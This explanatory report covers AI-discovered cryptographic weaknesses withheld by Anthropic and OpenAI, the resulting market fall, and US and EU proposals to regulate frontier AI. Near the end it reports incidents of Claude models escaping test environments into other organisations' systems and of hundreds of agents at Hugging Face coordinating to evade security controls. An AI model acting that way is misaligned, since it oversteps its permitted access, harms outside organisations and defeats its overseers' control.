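When a customer opens a bank's website, the browser and the bank need a shared secret key to scramble what they send each other. Public-key cryptography lets them agree on one over a line that anyone might be watching. The bank has two linked keys, a public one that anyone can see and a private one that it keeps to itself. It uses the private key to make a digital signature, and the browser checks the signature with the public key to confirm that it has reached the real bank. The two sides then use similar mathematics to agree on a temporary secret key, which a faster cipher uses to scramble the passwords and payments.

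An attacker who could work out the bank's private key could pass off a fake site as the bank's. One who could break the key agreement could read the customer's traffic, including traffic recorded years earlier.

Public-key cryptography is safe because some calculations are easy in one direction and very hard in the other. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) gives the example of RSA, a widely used method that multiplies two large secret prime numbers to make a public key. Anyone can multiply 53 by 61 to get 3,233, but finding those two primes from 3,233 takes longer. In RSA-2048 the product has 617 digits, and nobody has published a way to find its primes in a useful time on an ordinary computer. The other common method, elliptic-curve cryptography, relies on a different hard problem and uses much shorter keys, often of 256 bits.

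A large enough quantum computer could solve both problems, though nobody has built one. Post-quantum standards are replacements based on problems that should be hard for quantum computers too. The US standards agency NIST published the first of them in 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI say their findings do not affect these standards.

### What officials confirmed

The first official word came on 2 December, three days before the companies' statement. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, told the operators of the most sensitive US networks that day to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. In a separate statement with two other agencies, the NSA wrote that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, but that these posed no "immediate and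 widespread threat". Eight technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, backed the call to move faster. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto) quotes the cryptography researcher Edoardo Persichetti, who called such a warning "quite rare".

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed the discovery the next day. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms "currently in use". He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it, and said people generally "should not worry about their bank account security". The NCSC had learned of the discovery from the US through classified channels, so its confirmation is not fully independent. But it is part of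 the codebreaking agency GCHQ and has the expertise to judge such a result.

Also on 3 December, the Financial Times reported that the findings did not break RSA-2048, citing two people familiar with the matter, according to bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026). If the sources are right, elliptic curves are the most likely target. Soghoian's *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) describes other clues. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the algorithms in the NSA's guidance that the secret might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves using ordinary computers. The security writer Bruce Schneier had heard from a source he trusted that one such curve, P-256, was "broken", but warned that cryptographers use the word differently from other people.

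The best published general attack on a 256-bit curve takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, or around 11 trillion years on a machine doing a billion billion steps a second. Cryptographers would call the curve broken if someone found an attack that took only 2¹⁰⁰ steps, yet the same machine would still need about 40,000 years to run it. An attack of 2⁸⁰ steps would take two weeks. The official assurances suggest that the real finding is nearer the harmless end of this range, but the public doesn't know how many steps the attack needs.

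Many people also confused the secret findings with research that Anthropic had published on 30 November. That research described a theoretical attack on lattices, the mathematics behind most of the new post-quantum standards. According to Soghoian, outside cryptographers judged it interesting but no threat to anything in use. Whitehouse said the secret discovery was "not in the same ballpark".

### The fall in Bitcoin

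Bitcoin uses elliptic-curve signatures to check that the person spending coins holds the right private key. An attacker who could compute private keys from public ones could take other people's coins, and no bank could reverse the transfer. Investors could not tell whether the discovery applied to Bitcoin's signatures.

Bitcoin fell almost 14% on 3 December before recovering slightly to $52,838, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Bitcoin tumbles nearly 14% as encryption alert dents sentiment* (2026). bloomingbit reported a drop of about 15% at one point that day, to around $51,000. Two days later, Bitcoin touched $40,907, its lowest level since January 2024 and about half its 4 November price, according to CNBC figures cited in Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022* (2026).

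The encryption warning did not cause all of Bitcoin's fall. Cabral notes in *Bitcoin nears three-year low as AI encryption fears grow* (2026) that the price had been falling since the theft from the exchange Binance in October. The investor Martin Shkreli added to the fear on 4 December by writing, incorrectly, that OpenAI had proved that ordinary computers can efficiently solve anything a quantum computer can. OpenAI's chief research officer denied it, but Bitcoin kept falling.

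Cameron Winklevoss, a co-founder of the crypto exchange Gemini, pointed out that Bitcoin does not use P-256. This is reassuring only if the attack depends on a feature specific to that curve. Valsorda's guess covers 256-bit curves more generally, including Bitcoin's.

Bitcoin is also unusually hard to upgrade because nobody is in charge of it. Its last upgrade took three years. Standard Chartered halved its 2027 forecast for Bitcoin's price to $100,000. A Bernstein analyst quoted in *Bitcoin Crashes as NSA Sparks Fears of Crypto Apocalypse* (Tangermann, 2026) said the price had become "a prediction market" on whether the upgrade would come in time.

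If Bitcoin's curve is unaffected, secrecy is probably to blame for a good part of the crash, which an official statement could have prevented. But if the curve is affected, disclosing that would have made the crash much worse.

### Years instead of days

The makers of a well-run browser can patch an ordinary software flaw within days. Cryptographic algorithms are built into browsers, servers, bank cards, payment terminals and the signatures on software updates. Both ends of a connection have to support a new algorithm before either can use it. Some devices have the old algorithm built into their chips, and the NSA warned that buying more of these devices now could lead to "costly hardware replacement" later.

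The deadlines show how long organisations expect the move to take.

| Who has to move | What | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Their own systems | First half of 2027, critical systems earlier |
| Cloudflare | All products and internal infrastructure | 2027, brought forward from 2029 |
| UK organisations | Highest-priority systems | End of 2030 |
| US agencies | Most important systems | 2030 for agreeing keys, 2031 for signatures |
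| US agencies | Everything else | 2035 |

The move to post-quantum cryptography had begun long before December, because people expected quantum computers to arrive eventually. Whitehouse said that about 70% of UK internet traffic already has post-quantum encryption. Old equipment and digital signatures will probably take the longest to convert.

A patch stops anyone from using the flaw against a machine that has installed it, but new encryption can't protect messages that someone has already recorded. The NSA says adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read later. A bank password recorded this year will be useless once the customer changes it, but a medical record or a diplomatic cable may still be sensitive in 2040.

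Soghoian warns that moving too fast could take down important systems, and fears a rush like the one to fix computers before the year 2000, but without the years of planning and testing. The replacement algorithms may also need replacing one day. Anthropic said its lattice results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices", according to Matishak and Martin. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* therefore advises organisations to make algorithms easy to change, so that the next change is less painful than this one.

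### The case for secrecy

The long migration is the best argument for withholding the method. A standard 90-day disclosure deadline would expire years before most organisations had moved, and attackers could use the published method against those that hadn't. Publication would do little for defenders, because vendors don't need the technical details to write a fix. The replacements already exist, and the advice to adopt them would be the same with or without the details.

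Anthropic does not appear to withhold cryptographic findings routinely, since it has also published some when it saw no danger in doing so. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks its researchers had found using Mythos Preview. One weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and the other worked on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither affected a system in use.

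Anthropic and OpenAI say they search for such weaknesses because finding them early gives defenders time. In July, Willison (2026) quoted a related argument that there "could not be a better time" for AI to get good at breaking codes, since the world is replacing its algorithms anyway. That is a good defence of the research, though it supports testing the new algorithms more than attacking the old ones.

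### The case against it

Users can't judge how exposed they are. NIST's only statement that week named no algorithms, and Soghoian complains that it did not seem to address the secret findings. A small bank that uses both RSA and elliptic curves doesn't know which to replace first. The NSA's guidance helps a little. It lists methods to find and remove, and suggests larger versions of older algorithms as a stopgap. But none of the listed methods had been approved for national security systems, so their being listed doesn't mean anyone has weakened them.

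Nobody outside a small group can check the findings either. The cryptographer Matthew Green explained in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that a complete attack is easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys. An attack that only speeds up the work is harder to check. A computer-checked proof helps, but experts still have to make sure that it proves the right thing. Anthropic showed its lattice results to outside cryptographers before publishing them, but Soghoian's understanding is that those who know about the withheld findings are sworn to secrecy.

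The joint statement contains no hash like those Anthropic published in April for its hidden bug reports. Including one would have taken almost no effort and let the companies prove later what they knew by 5 December.

Meanwhile, those who know about the findings have an advantage. Anthropic and OpenAI can fix their most exposed systems first, as can Cloudflare, whose chief executive said it had been briefed. The NSA can do the same and, if the attack is practical, could also read the messages of foreign governments that have not stopped using the affected encryption. The US restricted encryption exports in the 1990s because it wanted to read foreign communications, so its interests may differ from those of ordinary users.

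Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses. There is no public evidence that it did, and only people with access to classified information could say. If it did, years of warning were lost. The US government has a process for deciding whether to disclose security flaws it finds, but Soghoian thinks it favours secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics behind cryptography. He wants people from outside the intelligence agencies to take part in these decisions.

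These objections are much stronger against hiding the names of the algorithms than against hiding the method. Naming the algorithms would tell attackers where to look, but the NSA's list and Schneier's source have already pointed them towards elliptic curves. The companies could officially name the algorithms and give a rough estimate of how much work the attack takes, while keeping the method secret. This would let banks set priorities and would end many rumours.

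### How long the secret can last

Two companies found weaknesses within months of each other, so a third with a similar model could well do the same. The joint statement notes that there are also AI laboratories outside the United States. It cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Her argument supports the companies' research, but it also means they can't expect the weaknesses to stay secret.

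The companies have not said whether they found the same weaknesses, and how much the coincidence shows depends on that. The overlap between their findings could be used to estimate how many weaknesses exist, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake from the overlap between two catches. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each company found four weaknesses and three were the same. The estimate would be about five in all (4 × 4 ÷ 3), and another search of equal quality would have roughly a 75% chance of finding any particular one. If only one was the same, the estimate would rise to 16 and the chance would fall to 25%. Others would then be less likely to find each withheld weakness, but far more weaknesses would remain undiscovered.

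The estimate assumes that the two searches were independent and that all the weaknesses are equally easy to find, but neither is likely. Both companies train their models on much the same published mathematics, so both models may find the same easy results first.

The time it takes others to rediscover a withheld finding varies. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at GCHQ, invented what is now called RSA, and the agency kept it secret. Three academics in the US reinvented it four years later. In 1974 IBM researchers discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of attacking ciphers, and kept it quiet at the NSA's request. Academics took about 15 years to find and publish it. AI has probably shortened such intervals, and every rival can learn from the announcement that there is something to find.

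Open-weight models took about seven months to match Mythos Preview at attacking networks, and a similar gap in cryptography would close some time in 2027. That would suit Anthropic and OpenAI, which plan to have moved their own systems by the middle of that year, but it would leave most other organisations exposed. The comparison is a rough guide at best, because breaking into a simulated network is very different from finding new mathematics, and nobody has measured how far open-weight models trail American ones in mathematical discovery.

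Two discoveries don't prove that China or anyone else already has the result, or that the attack would work in practice. Geller (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. But a government that found a practical attack would have strong reason to use it secretly, so the lack of public evidence is only mildly reassuring.

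## Proposals to put access restrictions into law

No law obliged Anthropic and OpenAI to consult the government before withholding their cryptographic findings. Companies also adopted most of the other access restrictions of 2026 voluntarily or because officials asked. In early December, no American statute clearly let the federal government stop a company from releasing a dangerous model to Americans. The Commerce Department could try another is-informed letter, on the same disputed legal basis as in June. The European Commission had a clearer power, but only over models offered in the EU. Three proposals before Congress would give the US government a power of its own.

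### The June order

President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on 2 June, a week before Anthropic released Fable 5. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* called it a scaled-back order that retreated from stricter oversight of the industry. The order stated that it did not create mandatory licensing of models, and it relied on a voluntary framework for government review of them.

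The administration kept that framework confidential. On 9 September a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish it. Their letter, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), said the government's process for reviewing frontier systems "must be public". The government has a decent case for keeping the test questions secret, because a developer could train its model on them. Secrecy about the procedure is harder to defend, because a company can't prepare for criteria it hasn't seen and outsiders can't tell whether officials treat competing companies alike.

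The reviews have also been less voluntary than the order suggests. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and Anthropic got the export-control order within hours of refusing to withdraw Fable 5. Any company that gets such a request now knows that refusing may lead to export controls.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists them as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The accord fills one page, plus another for the signatures, and describes four layers of control:

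1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
2. A separate internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that problems get fixed.

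The companies also promised to meet regularly to agree on standards, and to make sure their models don't hack into systems in unintended ways. Several had recently disclosed incidents of such hacking.

None of the four layers sets rules for when a company must hold a model back or who may use it. If an auditor reported that a filter was inadequate, the board committee would have to ensure it was fixed, but the company could argue that the fix can wait until after the launch. Microsoft and Amazon also did not sign the accord, although many customers reach AI models through their cloud services.

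The first deadlines came two months later. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that the White House's AI task force, SI Force, gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. According to Reuters, the companies must also form their internal safety teams by then, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Companies therefore have to choose auditors a month before the deadline for deciding what the auditors should check.

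A company that misses a deadline breaks no law. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. He also compared it to a constitution, while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A company could still face a deception case if it falsely told customers or investors it had passed an audit, but probably not if it openly skipped the audit.

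The text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations. Until then, the main penalties are embarrassment and whatever pressure the White House chooses to apply.

### What state and EU law already require

California's law on frontier models, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and to publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. The law also protects whistleblowers, but it does not let California refuse or delay a release.

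The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Lawmakers dropped the ban in amendments they agreed with the governor. From January 2027, the act requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

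Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* describes it as the state's response to the other two. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission, test how the model responds to attacks, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The developer doesn't need approval before releasing the model, but since August 2026 the Commission has been able to require a developer to restrict a model, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it. The Commission can also fine a developer that doesn't comply up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15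 million, whichever is higher.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|
| Framework under the June order | Voluntary | Officials can test a model and ask for limits |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | None |
| US export-control letter | Legally disputed; last used in June | Can require a licence for foreign users |
| California SB 53 | In force | None |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | None |
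| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect January 2027 | None |
| EU AI Act | In force | Can restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU |

The Commission's power to order a model's withdrawal would have been little use in the main European dispute of 2026, because that dispute was about banks that could not get Mythos. The power is also weak against open weights that people have already downloaded.

### Three proposals in Congress

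The federal proposals changed considerably during the year. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. LawAI compares the draft's transparency and incident reporting duties to those in California and New York. The draft would also have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

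In July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among the cosponsors. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill's duties grow with the size of the developer, and it was meant to avoid a patchwork of state rules. By September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). That draft would also have overridden state laws.

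By early December there were three leading proposals. Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. On 2 December, two Democrats and a Republican released draft text of the SAFE AI Act. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act the next day, according to Targeted News Service. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Hashim and colleagues call it a remarkable shift that none of them would override stronger state laws.

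| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines the model | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside the company |
| What triggers a review | Continuous checks on the largest developers (July version) | A planned release of an advanced model | Planned use inside or outside the company |
| Is approval needed before release? | No | Yes | The model must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block it |
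| Consequences for the developer | Emergency order; up to $1 million per violation per day (July version) | No release without approval | Civil penalties, emergency halt, liability to third parties |

#### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act gives companies the most freedom, because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Under the July version, as described in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), the Commerce Department would license independent verification organisations, and every very large developer would have to hire one. The verifier could see unredacted records at any time and would judge whether the company's own framework kept catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. If the verifier concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who could then consider an emergency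 order.

The company hires its own verifier, which creates a conflict of interest. Accountants and credit-rating agencies have the same conflict, and before the 2008 financial crisis the agencies gave top ratings to many bad mortgage securities. The bill reduces the problem by letting the government revoke a verifier's licence and by forbidding verifiers to make material misrepresentations in their reports. A verifier that depends on three or four customers would still be under pressure to keep them.

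The maximum fine for a single violation is $365 million a year, far more than a state fine of $1 million. But in September OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in new funding, so a determined company could afford the fine. An emergency order would be a stronger deterrent to such a company.

#### The MONITOR Act

The MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system, requiring companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this in effect formalises the Trump administration's current approach. If they are right, officials have since come close to imposing the kind of licensing that the June order disclaimed.

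Putting the practice into a statute would let Congress set criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal, all of which were missing when officials approved Anthropic's and OpenAI's customers in June. Without them, the law might not survive a court challenge. The appeals panel in *Bernstein* objected to encryption licensing partly because it lacked such limits. A developer that wanted to publish a model's weights could make a similar argument, though it would have to persuade a court that weights count as speech.

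Approval before release depends on what testers have found by then. Fable 5 did well in testing and would probably have received a licence before Amazon reported a jailbreak. A licensing law therefore also needs a procedure for problems found after release, including a standard for how serious a jailbreak must be before the government can suspend a model.

#### The SAFE AI Act

The SAFE AI Act is the toughest of the three. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly keeps inspectors stationed at each American nuclear power plant. An inspector on site sees routine work as well as what the company prepares for a formal visit. But inspectors who spend years with the same engineers may start to see things the way the engineers do, which is partly why the commission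 rotates them.

In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement from Representative Sara Jacobs's office, Jacobs describes the emergency power as targeted at models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Celeste Maloy, the Republican sponsor, stresses clear rules and an outside check on the companies' work.

The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Suppose a model gets onto the internet during testing and damages a hospital's records. Under ordinary negligence law, the hospital would usually have to prove that the developer had been careless, which is difficult without knowing what happened inside the company. Liability for the action itself would make the hospital's case easier and give developers a reason to guard against accidents that no regulator had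 thought of. This rule suits accidents much better than misuse, because when a criminal uses a model to break into a bank, the user intended the break-in.

Its most unusual provision lets CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, require companies to set and keep limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow or on the inputs to development. CAISI could also require a certain level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. A limit on inputs such as computing power would be fairly easy to check, but capabilities could still grow as better algorithms get more out of the same chips. Limiting capabilities directly would restrict the right thing, but they are much harder to measure because models keep reaching the maximum scores on tests.

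The draft's biggest problem is that most of it would not take effect for 18 months, although the emergency power would start almost immediately. If Congress passed the act in March 2027, which would be very fast, the delayed measures would begin in September 2028. Open-weight developers took about seven months to match Mythos Preview at attacking networks, so in 18 months they could catch up with the frontier twice. Some delay is unavoidable, because the government has to hire evaluators who could earn far more at the companies they would evaluate.

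#### Their chances

A new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then must be reintroduced. The MONITOR Act therefore had one month to pass, and the SAFE AI Act was still a draft that its sponsors wanted comments on. Democrats will control Congress from January, but Trump can veto a bill and has resisted calls for new AI rules. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, which would require many Republican votes, and so far only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor.

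Anthropic was also circulating a draft bill, which Politico published in October. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the bill is much weaker than the July FRONTIER Act and may make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. That could happen if the bill replaced the government's present vague powers with a narrow one that applied only above a high threshold of harm. Anthropic has a fair reason to want a defined threshold after what happened in June. But Amodei had argued that same month for a government power to block models, and such a power would be of little use if officials could hardly ever exercise it.

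### Hazard levels from laboratories and nuclear sites

A law restricting access to AI models must specify which models need which precautions. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes sorting models into hazard levels, an approach borrowed from nuclear facilities and biosafety laboratories.

Biology laboratories in the US work at one of four biosafety levels. Level 1 is for microbes that don't normally make healthy adults ill, which a school could handle on an open bench. Level 2 covers moderate hazards, such as the staphylococcus bacteria that infect wounds. Level 3 is for diseases such as tuberculosis that can spread through the air, and the laboratory has to control who enters and keep air flowing inwards. Level 4 is for viruses like Ebola that are often fatal and hard to treat, and staff work in sealed suits or with sealed cabinets.

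The US Department of Energy classifies its nuclear facilities by how far the harm from an accident could reach. In category 3 the serious effects would stay close to the accident, in category 2 they could spread across the site, and in category 1 they could reach people outside it. The category depends mainly on how much radioactive material the facility holds. Before a facility opens, its operator has to write a safety analysis and the department has to approve it.

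Both systems tie the precautions to the hazard in advance, so nobody has to negotiate them during a crisis. A law on AI could do the same. A model that helped only with attacks people can already carry out might need no special restrictions. One that let a novice write working exploits might be limited to verified users, with strong protection for its weights. One that could guide someone through making a pandemic virus might be limited to a few vetted laboratories, and nobody could publish its weights without government approval.

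AI companies already use similar systems of levels. In 2023 Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels loosely on the biosafety levels, and OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra at the top of its own scale for cyber risk. Such a system does not protect people from hazards it leaves out. Anthropic's formal policy, for example, did not cover ordinary hacking skill, which was the main reason the company withheld Mythos Preview.

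A model's hazard is also less stable than a microbe's. A model can become more dangerous as soon as somebody finds a jailbreak or connects it to better tools, and it can need less protection once anyone can download an equivalent. Regulators would have to review the levels every few months and be willing to lower some of them.

### Microsoft's proposal

In December Microsoft, which had not signed the accord, published a plan for binding rules. *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) says government testing before release should be mandatory for the most advanced models. Companies would still test their own models and hire qualified outside assessors, and outside scrutiny would increase with the risk. The government would test for the most serious dangers, since it has expertise and sensitive data that private testers lack. For example, CAISI can check whether a model can provide classified information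 about weapons, which private auditors mostly cannot do.

Microsoft wants legislators to create a range of measures in advance, so that officials can respond to the results with the mildest one that works. They would begin by asking for more information, testing, safeguards or monitoring, and could then set conditions on how a company deploys a model. If that were not enough, they could restrict access to computing power or allow "stronger public control". Microsoft doesn't call this nationalisation, but by accepting public control of some AI it has moved slightly closer to Spencer Ackerman's position.

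Microsoft also proposes limits on AI systems that do AI research by themselves, and these limits would tighten as the systems became more capable and more independent. Research that people direct with the help of AI could continue. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, wrote that in 2027 governments will need to define "the safe frontier for AI development in ...", Newsweek reported.

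#### Checks on customers

Microsoft wants several parts of the AI industry to run "know your customer" checks like those at banks. The checks would cover anyone who rents enough computing power to train a frontier model or who gets special access to high-risk capabilities.

Suppose a newly registered company in Delaware asks a cloud provider for 20,000 chips for three months. The provider would check that the company exists, find out who controls it and ask what the chips are for. If the owner turned out to be a foreign military contractor, the provider would refuse. Microsoft's version of the checks continues after the customer signs up, so the provider would also investigate if a different group later began using the account.

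OpenAI's version of trusted access already covers the second group of customers. The checks on computing power are the larger change, because they apply even to people who never use an American company's model. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a narrower rule that would have required American cloud providers to verify their foreign customers and report some who trained large models.

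Customer checks don't stop someone from running an open-weight model on their own machines, and a customer refused by one country's providers can try another's. Microsoft proposes a common international standard for the checks so that criminals can't seek out the country with the weakest ones. For open-weight models, it relies on resilience. It wants governments and companies to use the adaptation buffer, the time between a breakthrough and its wider spread, to fix vulnerabilities, help critical open-source projects and screen orders for dangerous DNA sequences.

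Part of the plan covers AI agents, which are systems that act by themselves. Each agent would have its own identity, an accountable owner and only the permissions it needs. High-risk systems would have a mechanism, controlled from outside the model, to pause them or shut them down. The AI Deployer Council has warned that a sudden shutdown can cause damage, so hospitals and banks would want to know who can use the mechanism and on what grounds.

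### Whether such rules entrench large companies

Large companies can afford to comply with rules that small ones can't. Suppose, with invented figures, that testing, audits and legal work cost $10 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, and 20% for one that earns $50 million. The small company may give up or sell itself to the large one, which would leave defenders dependent on fewer suppliers.

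Microsoft would do well under its own plan. It already has the lawyers and testers it would need, and because it sells cloud computing, it would know which customers want enough chips to train a frontier model. It also wants governments to build on standards that the industry is developing, and a company can usually meet a standard easily if it helped to write it. Microsoft says governments should keep authority over the requirements and the important decisions, but that helps only if governments have enough experts of their own to disagree with the industry.

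Most of the proposals deal with the cost by exempting smaller companies. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican cosponsor of the July FRONTIER Act, said it focused on the handful of companies developing the most advanced AI. New York's duties and California's strictest ones start at $500 million in revenue. Microsoft's proposal would require government testing only for models at the true frontier. Training such a model costs far more than the tests would, so the rules would rarely be what stops a small company from building one.

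The exemptions also have a drawback, because revenue is a poor measure of danger. A developer with $400 million in revenue could publish weights as capable as Mythos 5 and have no obligations under New York's act. A rule based on what the model can do would cover that developer, but a small developer with a strong model would then have to pay for the full process. The government could pay for the testing, as it already does at CAISI, which would remove much of the burden but not the wait.

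The events of 2026 give little support to another assumption behind the objection, that an absence of rules is neutral between companies. No law required Anthropic to choose eleven large organisations as its named launch partners, and officials approved the customers for Mythos 5 without following any published criteria. A small security company would have a better chance of getting access under a statute with public criteria and a right of appeal. Whether these rules entrench large companies probably depends more on who can apply for access, and how quickly they get an answer, than on whether testing is mandatory.

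### Use behind closed doors

A law that applies only once a model is released does not cover what a company does with it before then. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, published by the Brennan Center for Justice, Toh (2026) argues that safeguards must also cover risky uses of advanced models out of public view.

A requirement to get approval before public release would not have applied to the tests involved in the 2026 incidents. Mascellino counts four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without permission. Newsweek describes another incident, at Hugging Face, in which hundreds of AI agents coordinated, got around security controls and broke into outside infrastructure.

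Existing laws cover internal use unevenly. California requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The EU's AI Act mostly exempts research before a model goes on the market, and its preamble suggests leaving out models that a company uses purely for internal processes. Anthropic's internal Model 2 could therefore largely fall outside the AI Act, the strongest law in force.

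The SAFE AI Act deals with internal use most directly, because its evaluators would test a model before the company's own staff could use it. A verifier under the July FRONTIER Act could also look at internal records, but would not have to approve anything. The approval in the MONITOR Act applies to a model's release. On the first day of California's new legislative session, lawmakers introduced bills on self-improving AI and independent oversight of frontier developers. Newsweek notes that the Great American AI Act, which nobody has formally introduced, could conflict with some of them.

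The start of internal use is harder to identify than the start of a release. Engineers try out unfinished versions of a model every day, and requiring a government test before each trial would halt development. A workable rule would need a clear trigger, such as the first time a model gets access to the company's own code or to the internet, or the first time more than a certain number of staff can use it. A short check at that point is practical, since Anthropic's own check of Mythos Preview took 24 hours, but it would be harder to get a government evaluator to finish one in a day.

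ARI's coalition objected to a confidential process that gives federal agencies priority access to frontier models, and some agencies wanted to use Mythos themselves. Commerce Department evaluators would be in an awkward position if they found that another part of the same administration was using a model in a risky way.
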